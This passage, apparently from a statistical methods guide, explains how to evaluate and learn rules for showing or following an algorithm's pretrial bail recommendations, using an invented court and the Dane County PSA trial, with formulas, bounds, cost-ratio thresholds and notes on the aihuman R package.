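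The bounds function in aihuman's *R/ability_compute_bounds.R* has the same problem with pscore as compute_wts_dr, so an estimated propensity needs the same correction in the output of compute_nuisance_functions. The bounds function's X option reports the bounds separately for groups such as men and women, but it doesn't refit the models for each group, so any feature that should narrow the bounds has to be in the models from the start.

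### Rules that nobody used in the study

Ben-Michael and colleagues note that A can be any rule whose decision an analyst can compute for every case, not just the recommendation that the judge saw. They evaluate a large language model's decisions this way. The judge's decisions and the outcomes stay the same, but the set of disagreements changes. An analyst can therefore use one trial to assess many algorithms, including some that didn't exist when it took place. The bounds can also help choose a follow rule, since a negative upper bound for some type of case means that the algorithm would do better there even in the worst case.

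How informative the result is depends on how lenient the new rule is. A rule that sets cash bail for everyone differs from the judge's decisions only for people she released, so the file contains every outcome needed for the comparison. In the invented court, its risk minus the judge's is exactly −0.153 + 0.627ℓ, or 0.474 at ℓ = 1. A rule that releases everyone differs only for the 220 people to whom she gave cash bail, whose outcomes are all missing. Bounding the number who would have offended if released separately for each recommendation, then adding the bounds, gives a total between 20 and 190. The difference in risk at ℓ = 1 is therefore between −0.18 and 0.16, which gives little indication of whether the rule or the judge is better.

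The new rule may use only information recorded for every case before the decision. An algorithm that uses police affidavits can't be evaluated if the researchers don't have the affidavits. The rule also must not have been trained on the outcomes of the cases used to evaluate it. An algorithm trained on the 780 people released in the unshown half could memorise which of them offended, and so appear better at identifying offenders than it would be in new cases. An analyst who trains a rule on the trial data should therefore keep some cases out of training and calculate the bounds on those.

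## Learning the rule and testing it before use

In the invented court, showing the judge the recommendation helps in some kinds of case and does harm in others. A provision rule can limit the recommendation to the kinds of case where it helps, and a follow rule can limit replacing the judge to those where the AI alone would do better. Ben-Michael and colleagues learn both rules from per-case scores like those used to compute the averages and bounds above. The examples below mostly use ℓ = 3, which makes one unnecessary cash bail as bad as three false negatives.

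### When to show the recommendation

A provision rule π gives each case a 1 (show) or a 0 (don't show) according to its recorded features, which may include the recommendation itself. To learn one:

1. Choose ℓ and calculate the doubly robust score difference, φ(1) − φ(0), for every case.
2. Choose the policy class Π, the set of rules to search.
3. For each rule in the class, add up the score differences of the cases where it shows the recommendation, and divide by the total number of cases, n.
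4. Pick the rule with the lowest result.

In symbols,

π̂ = argmin over π in Π of (1/n) × Σ π(Xᵢ) × {φᵢ(1) − φᵢ(0)}

The result in step 3 estimates how much a rule changes the risk compared with never showing the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues also considered the simpler goal of minimising the number of bad outcomes while capping the number of cash bail decisions. They rejected it because it is unclear how to set the cap.

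Suppose the rule can use only the recommendation. When the algorithm recommends release, showing the recommendation to the judge adds 20 false negatives per 1,000 cases and removes 30 false positives, so the risk changes by 0.020 − 3 × 0.030 = −0.070. When the algorithm recommends cash bail, showing it removes 10 false negatives per 1,000 cases and adds 10 false positives, so the risk changes by −0.010 + 3 × 0.010 = +0.020. The best rule therefore shows release recommendations and withholds cash bail recommendations.

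### When to follow the recommendation

For a follow rule, π = 1 means carrying out the AI's recommendation. The resulting change in risk can only be estimated as a range from the data, so Ben-Michael and colleagues replace the score difference with an estimate of the upper bound, U₀(x), and minimise the average of π(X) × U₀(X). The rule then replaces the judge's decision with the AI's recommendation only where the AI would do better even in the worst case consistent with the data.

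The upper bound is simpler if we write it separately for each recommendation:

- **Cash bail (A = 1):** U₀ = −(share released who offend) + ℓ × (share released who don't), both from the unshown half.
- **Release (A = 0):** U₀ = v(0) − (1 + ℓ) × max{0, TN_rel(1) − TN_rel(0)}.

Here v(0) is the share of cases where the judge chose cash bail but the algorithm didn't recommend it, among cases where the judge wasn't shown the recommendation. TN_rel(z) is the share of cases in half z where the algorithm recommended release and the judge released someone who didn't offend.

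Following a cash bail recommendation changes the risk by exactly −0.063 + 3 × 0.117 = +0.288, because the file has the outcome of everyone whose treatment would change. At most 70 of the 100 people given cash bail against a release recommendation would have offended if released. Following that recommendation therefore adds at most 70 false negatives and removes at least 30 false positives, which changes the risk by at most 0.070 − 3 × 0.030 = −0.020.

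With only the recommendation to go on, there are four possible rules of each kind:

| Use the AI recommendation | Showing it: change in risk | Following it: worst-case change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Only when it is release | −0.070 | −0.020 |
| Only when it is cash bail | +0.020 | +0.288 |
| Always | −0.050 | +0.268 |

The case for following a release recommendation depends entirely on the shown half. If the court had never shown the judge a recommendation, the second term of U₀ would disappear and leave v(0) = 0.100. In the worst case, all 100 people given cash bail would have offended, so the judge made no false positives among them and raising ℓ wouldn't help. Because a share can't be negative, the worst case with the unshown half alone never supports following "do nothing" when the person would intervene, though it can still support following "intervene".

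### What the caution costs

With only the unshown half, following release recommendations at ℓ = 3 could change the risk by between −0.300 and +0.100. The worst-case rule leaves the decision to the judge, giving up a possible 0.300 reduction in risk to avoid a possible 0.100 increase.

*Minimax regret* is a less cautious criterion. The regret of a choice is how much its risk exceeds that of the best available choice, and the criterion picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regret is 0.100 for following the algorithm and 0.300 for keeping the judge, so following is the minimax-regret choice. With two options and one type of case, this amounts to following the algorithm whenever the midpoint of the range is negative. Following it in a randomly chosen three quarters of these cases would reduce the maximum regret to 0.075, but a court would struggle to justify treating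 identical people differently by chance.

With both halves of the data, the range is −0.220 to −0.020, and the two criteria agree.

The worst-case rule also depends on which system is the baseline. Human-alone is a natural baseline where the law requires a judge to decide, or where nobody has used the algorithm before. But if a lender's credit model already makes the decisions and the lender is considering handing some of them to staff, the rule would keep the model unless the lower bound on the model's risk minus the staff's were above zero. If that difference also ranged from −0.300 to +0.100, the rule would keep whichever system was already in place.

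A court where judges routinely see the recommendation should probably use human-with-AI as its baseline. In the invented court, replacing that system with the algorithm in cases where it recommends release changes the risk by between −0.150 and +0.050. Because the risk could rise by 0.050, the worst case no longer supports following the recommendation, although it did when the baseline was the judge deciding alone.

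Another option is to drop the baseline and choose the system whose worst-case risk is lower. In the unshown half alone, cases with a release recommendation contribute at most 0.390 to the judge's risk and at most 0.190 to the algorithm's, which favours the algorithm. This comparison is hard to defend because the judge's worst case requires that none of the 100 people given cash bail would have offended, while the algorithm's requires that all of them would have.

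### A three-way rule

Ben-Michael and colleagues learn the two rules separately, but a court might want one rule that sends each case to the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, or the algorithm alone. The version here extends their method by giving each case three scores relative to the judge alone: zero for the judge alone, the score difference for showing the recommendation, and the upper-bound score for following it. It then chooses the three-way rule with the lowest total score.

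| Recommendation | Judge alone | Judge sees recommendation | AI alone | Choice by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | −0.070 | −0.220 to −0.020 | Judge sees recommendation |
| Cash bail | 0 | +0.020 | +0.288 | Judge alone |

The worst case would never strictly favour the AI alone for a release recommendation, at any ℓ, if the rule can use every feature that goes into the bounds. For each type of case, one half of the study has at least as many released non-offenders as the other. In the worst case, everyone to whom the judge gave cash bail in that half would have offended. Compared with her decisions there, the algorithm then makes extra false negatives and removes no false positives. Either the judge alone or the judge with the recommendation therefore does at least as well. (The argument can fail for coarser rules, for example if the bounds use age but the rule doesn't.)

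The AI alone can still do better than the judge alone when it recommends cash bail. At ℓ = 3, this would happen if more than three quarters of the people she released against the recommendation offended, but in the invented court 35% did.

Minimax regret gives a different three-way rule. For release recommendations, the maximum regret is 0.050 for using the AI alone and 0.150 for showing the judge the recommendation. A court therefore has to decide how to treat missing outcomes before it adopts a three-way rule.

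### Choosing the policy class

If the class included every possible rule, the procedure could select each case with a negative score, and so fit mostly noise. The class needs to be small enough to learn a rule from the available data, and its rules need to be simple enough for a clerk to apply before the hearing.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use *monotone score tables* for bail. Each combination of the three PSA scores has its own cell, marked "show" or "don't show". In an increasing table, raising any score never changes the answer from "show" to "don't show". Two of the scores have six levels and the third has two, so each table has 72 cells. There are about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible tables, but only 226,512 are increasing. The analyst adds up the case scores within each cell, and an optimisation program finds the best monotone table.

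The monotone restriction makes sense if the recommendation becomes steadily more useful, or less useful, as risk rises. But a judge may need help most with medium-risk cases, where she is unsure, and a monotone table can't show the recommendation only for those cases.

*Shallow trees* can set different rules for different groups. A tree of depth two asks at most two yes-or-no questions about each case, such as "Did the algorithm recommend release?" and "Is the person under 30?" In the invented court, the previous section split the release recommendations by age. At ℓ = 3, showing these recommendations changes the risk by −0.070 overall, with people under 30 contributing −0.115 and older people +0.045. A tree that shows them only for the younger group therefore has an estimated effect of −0.115, compared with −0.070 for the rule that ignores age. When the choice is whether to follow the recommendations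 rather than whether to show them, the worst-case change improves from −0.020 to −0.080. Trees can be unstable, however, because a few different outcomes may change the first question and therefore the whole rule.

*Linear rules* assign points to features such as age, charges and missed court dates, and show the recommendation if their sum passes a threshold. They can combine many features, but each feature counts the same way in every case. They are also harder to fit, because the total score jumps as cases cross the threshold instead of changing smoothly with the points.

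### How far the learned rule may fall short

Athey and Wager (2021), in *Policy Learning With Observational Data*, study how to learn treatment rules within a limited class from doubly robust scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues build on this work in Theorem 5, which limits the *excess risk* of a learned provision rule, meaning its true risk minus that of the best rule in the class. Theorem S2 in the supplement by Ben-Michael and colleagues does the same for the follow rule's worst-case risk. Each limit is a sum of terms:

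| Source of error | Provision rule (Theorem 5) | Follow rule (Theorem S2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong models and wrong propensity | C × (errors in decision and outcome models) × ‖ê − e‖ | The same form, with the models that use A included |
| Picking the wrong half for the bound | None | 2C × (largest model errors)^(1 + α) |
| Searching the class | (1 + 4/η)(1 + ℓ) × Rₙ(Π) | (1 + 2/η)(4 + 6ℓ) × Rₙ(Π) |
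| Bad luck in the sample | t/√n | t/√n |

Both limits hold with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2), and C is an unspecified constant. The first term is the doubly robust product from earlier, so it disappears in a trial that uses the known propensity. The second term remains in such a trial, as with the bounds themselves.

The third term accounts for having many rules to choose from. Rₙ(Π) is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Suppose a coin flip gives each case +1 or −1, and a rule's score is the sum of these numbers over the cases it selects, divided by n. The complexity is the furthest from zero that any rule's score gets, averaged over many sets of coin flips. A class that can pick out almost any set of cases has a high complexity.

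For many classes, Rₙ(Π) is of order √(v/n), where v is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of showing and not showing. With 2,000 cases, √(v/n) is 0.07 for the increasing tables, which have v = 11, and 0.19 for the unrestricted tables, which have v = 72. A linear rule with p features and a free threshold has v = p + 1.

The multipliers depend on overlap and costs. With η = 0.5 and ℓ = 3, the multiplier is 36 for provision and 110 for following. If the propensity in the provision study could be as low as 0.05, the provision multiplier would rise to 324.

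These limits are too loose to use as numerical guarantees. For the increasing tables, 36 × 0.07 is about 2.7, and risk at ℓ = 3 can't exceed 3 anyway. The printed constants also need care, because the standard inequality behind the proofs would multiply the last term by the largest possible score, a factor the theorems leave out. The limits are still useful for showing that four times as many cases halve the third and fourth terms, and that a simpler class shrinks the third.

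A simpler class of rules may also exclude the best ones. The theorems compare the learned rule only with others in its class, so a rule that ignores age could have no excess risk and still miss the gain from using age. For the follow rule, the theorems compare worst cases, so they leave out any benefit a less cautious rule might have brought.

### Measuring value on held-out cases

As in the earlier example with 20 types of case, the winning rule's total makes it look better than it is, even with only four rules to choose from. At ℓ = 3, the estimated effect of showing the recommendation has a standard error of 0.059 for release recommendations and 0.040 for cash bail ones. If both true effects were zero, the procedure would still show the recommendation in any group whose estimate happened to be negative, and the rule would seem to cut the risk by about 0.039 on average.

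Cross-fitting doesn't solve this problem, because each case's outcome still enters its own score, and the procedure uses the scores to choose the rule. The analyst needs a separate set of cases:

1. Before fitting anything, set aside some of the cases at random, keeping all of one person's cases together.
2. Fit the models and learn the rule on the rest.
3. Score the held-out cases with the models from step 2.
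4. Average π̂(X) × {φ(1) − φ(0)} over all held-out cases. Calculate the standard error from these products as before.

A test should compare the rule with both always showing the recommendation and never showing it. Suppose someone had proposed the rule "show only release recommendations" before the invented court collected any data, so that all 2,000 cases could test it. The estimated difference from never showing is −0.070, with a 95% interval from −0.185 to 0.045. The estimated difference from always showing is −0.020, with a standard error of 0.040. The data don't establish that the rule is better than either alternative.

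Holding out half of the cases for testing would raise the first standard error from 0.059 to 0.083. To make better use of the data, the analyst can divide the cases into five folds, learn a rule on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. This tests five slightly different rules, so the average result describes the learning procedure more than the final rule. If the five rules differ a lot, there are probably too few cases to learn a rule of that class reliably.

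For a follow rule, the analyst should report held-out estimates of both ends of the range. The upper end also needs a confidence limit, because the worst-case criterion protects against missing outcomes but not against sampling error. In the invented court, the worst-case change of −0.020 has a standard error of about 0.061. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is +0.080, so a court that wanted protection against both would not follow the release recommendations.

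### Checking who gains and who loses

A rule can lower the overall risk while making decisions worse for some people. In the invented court's age data, the rule that shows every release recommendation lowers the overall risk by 0.070 but makes decisions worse for older people. Per 1,000 cases, people under 30 have 10 fewer false negatives and 35 fewer false positives, while older people have 30 more false negatives and 5 more false positives.

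The analyst should make this check for sex and race even if the rule doesn't use them, and report the two kinds of error separately. The analyst should choose a small number of groups in advance. In the example, the gain for younger people is 2.8 times its standard error, but the loss for older people is only 1.1 times its standard error. The evidence is too weak to conclude that the recommendation harms older people, but the possible loss is a reason to collect more data on them before adopting the rule.

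### When people respond to the rule

The learning procedure assumes that the judge will react to each recommendation as she did in the study. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tests how people's reactions affect the value of different algorithms. In its online experiment, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants saw the job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All engineering applicants were good hires, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who knew only the job, or only the personality type, could make the right decision 76% of the time.

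The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four algorithms or to no algorithm, with about 240 people for each algorithm and 120 in the control group. Participants could earn a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen decision was correct.

| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% | – |
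| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | Don't hire | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary Triage | Don't hire | No advice | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The Predictive algorithm makes the best decisions if an employer carries them out directly. The Complementary algorithm differs only in advising against hiring type E applicants, most of whom are good, although most of those outside engineering are bad. Following this advice for every type E applicant would be worse than hiring them all, but it helped participants more because they tended to override it for engineers, whom they knew to be good, and follow it for the others. McLaughlin and Spiess call this *selective compliance*. Participants given the Complementary algorithm made better decisions than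 both the control group and the best algorithm alone.

The task was artificial in that participants could look up how the algorithm worked and how jobs and personality types related to ability, which no judge can do for arrestees. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 still got at least one comprehension question about it wrong. The results were stronger among those who answered every question correctly.

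The estimated value of a provision rule already accounts for the judge following some recommendations and not others, because the scores use the decisions she made after seeing the recommendation. But that value applies only to the algorithm she saw. Researchers can use old data to bound how well a new algorithm would do alone, but they need a new study to estimate the effect of showing its recommendations to a judge.

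People may also react differently to the same recommendation if the rest of the rule changes. McLaughlin and Spiess combined their arms by choosing, for each personality type, the recommendation from the arm with the most correct decisions. If reactions didn't depend on the rest of the rule, and the estimates had no noise, this combination should have matched or beaten every arm. The combination was identical to the Triage algorithm, but participants given Triage scored 2.8 points below those given the Complementary algorithm. Either noise led to the wrong choice for some type, or people reacted to the algorithm as a whole, and a court that assembles a rule group by group risks both problems.

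A provision rule can affect a judge's decisions even when it withholds the recommendation. In the study, a missing printout meant only that the case had an odd number, but under the rule that shows only release recommendations, it means that the algorithm recommended cash bail. A judge who works this out knows every recommendation. If she reacts as she did to the printed ones, the rule changes the risk by −0.050, the same as always showing the recommendation, instead of −0.070. A rule that uses only facts the judge already has, such as age and charge, doesn't reveal the recommendation this way.

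Follow rules have a related problem. If the court automatically releases everyone with a release recommendation, the judge hears only the other 30% of cases. She may become harsher without seeing low-risk people for comparison, and the study has no evidence on how she decides under those conditions.

### A confirming trial

A trial of the finished rule can include these reactions if people work under the rule as they would in normal use. Assigning individual hearings to the rule or to current practice would prevent this, because judges could again interpret a missing printout in more than one way. It is better to assign each courtroom or judge to one of the two or, in courts with few judges, to assign long periods. The court should also tell the judges as much about the rule as it would after adopting it.

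By the supplement's formula, detecting a change of −0.070 with 80% power would take about 11,000 hearings if the scores vary as much as in the invented court, and more if the test assigns whole judges rather than single hearings. About 7,700 of the hearings would have a release recommendation. The other 3,300 add little information if both the rule and current practice withhold the recommendation, although they can show whether the judge has started to infer something from not getting one.

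Testing a follow rule is ethically harder because the algorithm would decide real cases. But the trial would also provide the outcomes missing from the original study, those of people whom the algorithm released and the judge would have given cash bail. A court could start with the types of case where even the upper confidence limit favours the algorithm, and have a judge review each release before it takes effect. If the judge can block releases, though, the trial would test the algorithm combined with the judge's review, not the algorithm alone.

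Once a provision rule is in permanent use, the court can keep checking it by making exceptions in one case out of ten, chosen at random. The propensity is then always 0.1 or 0.9, so the same scores can measure the rule's value again after the judges, the algorithm or the kinds of arrest have changed. If the court always followed the rule, overlap would fail, and later records couldn't show whether the rule still helped.

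## Finding the error costs at which the preferred choice changes

Most of the rules learned for the invented court use ℓ = 3. A court that weighs the two errors differently may need different rules, and an analyst can calculate the values of ℓ at which the conclusion changes.

### What a value of ℓ means

Suppose someone has a probability p of offending on a signature bond. Releasing them has an expected cost of p, and setting cash bail has an expected cost of ℓ(1 − p). Cash bail is therefore the better decision only if

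p > ℓ / (1 + ℓ)

| ℓ | Cash bail is right only if the chance of an offence is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

At ℓ = 3, an unnecessary cash bail is three times as bad as a false negative, so the judge should release someone with a 70% chance of offending. A person who agrees with that ratio may still object to that release.

The formula can also be used to derive the cost ratio from a risk threshold. Someone who thinks cash bail is justified above a risk of p has a cost ratio of ℓ = p / (1 − p). We can therefore elicit ℓ by asking an official how likely an offence must be before cash bail is justified, and how many unnecessary cash bails are as bad as one offence by a released person. If the official answers "50%" and "five", the first answer implies ℓ = 1 and the second implies ℓ = 0.2, or a threshold of 17%. The official can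 then compare the implications and decide which answer to change.

Asking decision makers for their ℓ is better than inferring it from their past decisions. A judge who sets cash bail for low-risk people may have a low ℓ, overestimate their risk, or have a reason unrelated to the outcome.

Choosing ℓ is a policy judgement that the analyst has no special authority to make. It is probably best made by whoever is responsible for bail policy, after hearing from people harmed by each kind of error. People may still disagree about ℓ. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) points out that decision makers in the same setting can reasonably weigh consequences differently for ethical, clinical or practical reasons. A court may also need more than one ℓ, since a missed court date is less serious than a violent crime.

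The algorithm's recommendation already reflects local values. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that each jurisdiction takes these values into account in its own formula for turning PSA scores into a recommendation. A formula that recommends cash bail for anyone with a risk above 30% implies ℓ = 0.43. A judge with ℓ = 3 would find this formula much too harsh, even if its risk estimates were perfect.

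Reporting results for a range of ℓ is safer than reporting them for one value. Readers can find the result for the ℓ they think is right, and the analyst can't pick the value that gives the most convenient answer.

### The invented court at every ℓ

If we ignore sampling error, the thresholds follow from the formulas for the risk differences. A comparison is ambiguous where the range of possible differences includes zero.

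| Comparison | Difference in risk | Which is better |
|---|---|---|
| Human-with-AI minus human-alone | 0.010 − 0.020ℓ | Human-alone below 0.5, human-with-AI above |
| AI-alone minus human-alone | −0.043 + 0.037ℓ to 0.007 + 0.087ℓ | Ambiguous below 1.16, human-alone above |
| AI-alone minus human-with-AI | −0.053 + 0.057ℓ to −0.003 + 0.107ℓ | AI-alone below 0.03, ambiguous up to 0.93, human-with-AI above |

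Above ℓ = 0.93, the judge with the recommendation is the best of the three systems. The AI alone is never shown to be the best. At extremely low values of ℓ, it does better than the judge with the recommendation, but so does the judge alone, and the data can't show whether the AI does better than the judge alone.

The thresholds are different for each recommendation:

| Recommendation | Showing it to the judge | Following it without the judge |
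|---|---|---|
| Release | Helps above 0.67, harms below | Helps above 2.33, harms below 0.25, ambiguous between |
| Cash bail | Helps below 1, harms above | Helps below 0.54, harms above |

The thresholds for following the AI recommendation match the table of risks. Of the 180 people whom the judge released against a cash bail recommendation, 35% offended, which is the risk at which cash bail becomes worthwhile when ℓ = 0.54. Of the 100 people given cash bail against a release recommendation, between 20% and 70% would have offended if released. These bounds correspond to ℓ = 0.25 and ℓ = 2.33.

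Suppose the court can combine only the decisions of the judge alone and the AI alone. When ℓ is below 0.25, it should set cash bail if either of them would, and when ℓ is above 2.33, only if both would.

### Testing each value of ℓ

To allow for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues test many values of ℓ and record which system the data favour at each one. Statisticians call this *inverting* a test. To compare the AI alone with the judge:

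1. Choose a grid of values of ℓ before looking at the results.
2. At each ℓ, use the same fitted models to estimate the lower and upper bounds on the AI's risk minus the judge's, with their standard errors.
3. Divide each bound by its standard error to get a z-score.
4. Label the value "human preferred" if the lower bound's z-score is at least 1.645, and "AI preferred" if the upper bound's z-score is −1.645 or less. Otherwise, label it "ambiguous".

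These two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level are equivalent to checking whether the confidence interval from the section on bounds lies entirely on one side of zero. The same procedure works for comparing the judge with and without the recommendation, except that a single estimate replaces both bounds.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100. In the Dane County data, the label changed from "ambiguous" to "human preferred" at ℓ = 1.78.

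In aihuman, the function plot_preference runs the tests and plots the result. Its manual page gives a default of 100 values of ℓ between 0.01 and 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The input z_compare sets whether the comparison uses the judge without the recommendation (0, the default) or with it (1). The function can't compare these two with each other, so the analyst has to run compute_stats_aipw at each ℓ for that comparison.

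The code in *R/ability_preference.R* requires two grouping variables, such as race and sex. The user should list the group names in x.order, because the default turns every name into a missing value. On the plot's axis, "5 x FP" means ℓ = 5 and "5 x FN" means ℓ = 0.2. In an observational study, the user needs to correct pscore first, as for the bounds function.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

An "ambiguous" label can result from sampling error, missing baseline outcomes, or both, so it doesn't mean that the two systems are equally good. Collecting more cases reduces only the sampling error.

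In the invented court, the judge alone beats the AI alone above ℓ = 1.16 if we ignore sampling error. With 2,000 cases and the recommendation as the only feature, the lower bound's z-score doesn't reach 1.645 until ℓ is about 8.3. If the proportions in the table stayed the same, the threshold would fall as the number of cases grew:

| Cases | "Human preferred" starts at about |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | ℓ = 8.3 |
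| 20,000 | ℓ = 1.8 |
| 200,000 | ℓ = 1.3 |
| Unlimited | ℓ = 1.16 |

Adding a useful feature can resolve ambiguity at values of ℓ below 1.16, where more cases can't help. Using the age groups from the section on bounds changes the lower bound to −0.033 + 0.047ℓ and reduces the threshold for unlimited data from 1.16 to 0.70.

All the ambiguity in comparing the judge with and without the recommendation comes from sampling error. With 2,000 cases, the z-score stays between −1 and 1 at every ℓ, so the whole grid is ambiguous and the threshold of 0.5 is only a best guess.

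### Running many tests

With 100 values of ℓ, plot_preference runs 1,000 tests, two at each value for each of five groups (everyone, two races and two sexes). It does not adjust for multiple testing.

Testing many values of ℓ raises the chance of a false label less than the same number of independent tests would, because neighbouring values give almost the same test. Each bound is the sum of two estimated numbers, one of them multiplied by ℓ, so all the bounds on the grid depend on the same two numbers. If the true lower bound in the invented court were zero at every ℓ, the chance of at least one false "human preferred" label would be about 9%, compared with 5% for a single test.

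An analyst making claims about the whole grid can replace 1.645 with 2.45. This cut-off comes from Scheffé's method for testing every combination of two estimates, and it keeps the chance of a false "human preferred" label below 5% however fine the grid is. The higher cut-off also reduces power. In the invented court, the z-score never exceeds 2.04, so no value of ℓ would get the label.

Testing five groups adds chances for error. A simple remedy is to divide the significance level of 0.05 by the number of groups, which gives 0.01. Someone who chose a single ℓ before seeing the data can use the ordinary test at that value.

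### Does the intervention work?

The thresholds are based on Y(0) alone, so they ignore whether cash bail prevents the offence. Imai, Shin and colleagues object that we can't tell how someone would respond to an intervention from their risk without one. Suppose two groups each have a 60% chance of offending on a signature bond. Cash bail cuts this to 10% in one group and has no effect in the other. At ℓ = 1, scoring by Y(0) favours cash bail for both groups.

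The objection has some force in bail cases. In their randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, Imai, Shin and colleagues looked at people whose judge hadn't seen the PSA's recommendation to release them. Within two years, police rearrested 14.0% of those given cash bail and 9.8% of those released. The judges may have given cash bail to riskier people, so the difference doesn't show that cash bail causes crime, but cash bail clearly doesn't prevent all crime.

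**Changing the costs.** The simplest reply is to use the separate costs for true positives (ℓ₁₁) and true negatives (ℓ₀₀), which needs no further assumptions about the data. From the formula in the supplement by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the preferred system is the same as with a single cost ratio of

(ℓ − ℓ₀₀) / (1 − ℓ₁₁)

provided that ℓ₁₁ is below 1 and ℓ₀₀ is below ℓ. If a court believes that cash bail prevents only half of offences, it might set ℓ₁₁ = 0.5. With ℓ = 1 and ℓ₀₀ = 0, the ratio is 2, so the court can use the same tables and read them at 2 instead of 1. But this applies one discount to everybody, and the court has to get its estimate of how well cash bail works from somewhere else.

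Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study losses that depend on both potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1). They call a loss *additive* if each potential outcome contributes its own term and any term that depends on their combination does not affect the choice of decision. They prove that, with two possible decisions, every additive loss ranks decision rules in the same order as some loss that uses only the decision made and the outcome that followed. For example, the compound outcome W ranks systems by their false positives and false negatives, although it contains only recorded decisions and outcomes.

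An analyst can therefore add 1 to W whenever someone offends after cash bail. Providing the recommendation at random is enough to compare the average W with and without it. Suppose that in the invented court, 50 of the 220 people given cash bail offended in the half where the recommendation was not shown, and 40 of the 190 in the half where it was. Showing the recommendation adds 10 offences after release but removes 10 after cash bail, so the difference in risk becomes −0.020ℓ. Showing it therefore helps at every ℓ, and there is no longer a threshold at 0.5.

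The comparison with the AI alone is now harder because nobody knows how the 180 people the judge released against a cash bail recommendation would have behaved with cash bail. The effect of following that recommendation, previously exactly −0.063 + 0.117ℓ, could now be anything from that value to 0.117 + 0.117ℓ, unless the shown half narrows the range.

Koch and Imai get a single number by assuming that the judge's decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases with the same recorded features, and that each type of case sometimes gets each decision. Under these assumptions, they prove that the data determine differences in risk between all decision rules only if the loss is additive. The main method needs neither assumption, which is its chief advantage.

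The first assumption is more believable in Utah, where judges decided from files without a live hearing. The researchers obtained the files and used a language model to convert the police affidavits into numbers they could adjust for. Those numbers could still miss details that influenced the judge.

The older Dane County analysis by Imai, Jiang and colleagues sorts people by how they would respond to cash bail, into preventable, risky and safe cases. This addresses the objection directly, because a useful recommendation should make cash bail more likely for preventable cases in particular. But part of the analysis assumes that the judge used no relevant information missing from the data. The three groups also leave out people who would offend only if given cash bail, which the Utah paper calls "backlash".

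If cash bail prevented every offence, everyone would be preventable or safe, and the two approaches would agree. More cash bail for preventable cases would mean a lower false negative rate, and more for safe cases would mean a higher false positive rate. (The supplement has these two rates the wrong way round.)

A court might think it worse to cause an offence through cash bail than to fail to prevent one. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) allows for such preferences, but the data can't fully determine the result even if the decision is random. Suppose 50% of some group would offend on a signature bond and 40% with cash bail. Cash bail might prevent offences by 10% of the group and cause none, or it might prevent offences by 50% and cause offences by a different 40%. If causing an offence counts twice as much as preventing one,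 the net benefit is 0.10 in the first case and 0.50 − 2 × 0.40 = −0.30 in the second.

Like follow rules, these rules minimise the worst-case loss relative to a baseline, so the preferred choice depends on the baseline. Here, they favour release when the baseline is never setting cash bail, and cash bail when the baseline is always setting it.

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue that these preferences can lead to absurd advice. Suppose a player can switch from a gun with a 1/6 chance of killing them to one with a 1/7 chance. If the two outcomes are independent, switching saves the player's life with probability 6/42 and kills them with probability 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved by it, the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

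Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make sense for bail. If cash bail prevents rearrest for 14% of people and causes it for 12%, a judge may reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes. They also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the axioms apply to all potential outcomes, not just the one that happens. This shows the preferences can be consistent, but not that a court should adopt them.

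The difficulty goes away if the intervention never causes a bad outcome. Koch and Imai prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, every loss based on the potential outcomes is then additive. This assumption may be plausible for some medical treatments, but it is doubtful for cash bail, since someone who can't pay may lose their job while in jail and become more likely to offend.

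## What the Dane County bail trial found

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these methods to their own randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County. Courts in more than 25 American states use the PSA, according to *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (Imai, 2026), a talk that covers the trial.

### The trial and its data

The PSA's scores for missed court dates and new crime run from 1 to 6, and its score for new violent crime is either yes or no. Dane County's formula for the recommendation combines these scores with factors such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour.

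The recommendation and the judge's decision each originally had three levels: a signature bond, a small cash bail or a large one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* puts the line between small and large at $1,000. Ben-Michael and colleagues merged the two cash levels.

Staff randomised whether judges received the AI recommendation from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Of the 1,891 first arrests in the analysis, 40% were of white men, 39% of non-white men, 13% of white women and 8% of non-white women. The published paper analyses new crimes, which followed in 25% of cases. The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues also analyses missed court dates (18%) and new violent crimes (5%).

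These results are interim and cover around 40% of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues ask readers to treat them as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings, but the paper's abstract omits this warning. Imai was still presenting the same interim results in February 2026. The full trial has about 4,700 cases. If the remaining cases resemble these, the standard error of the main comparison would fall from 0.036 to about 0.023, and the chance of detecting a 5-point change in wrong decisions would rise from 30% to about 60%.

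### How the recommendation changed decisions

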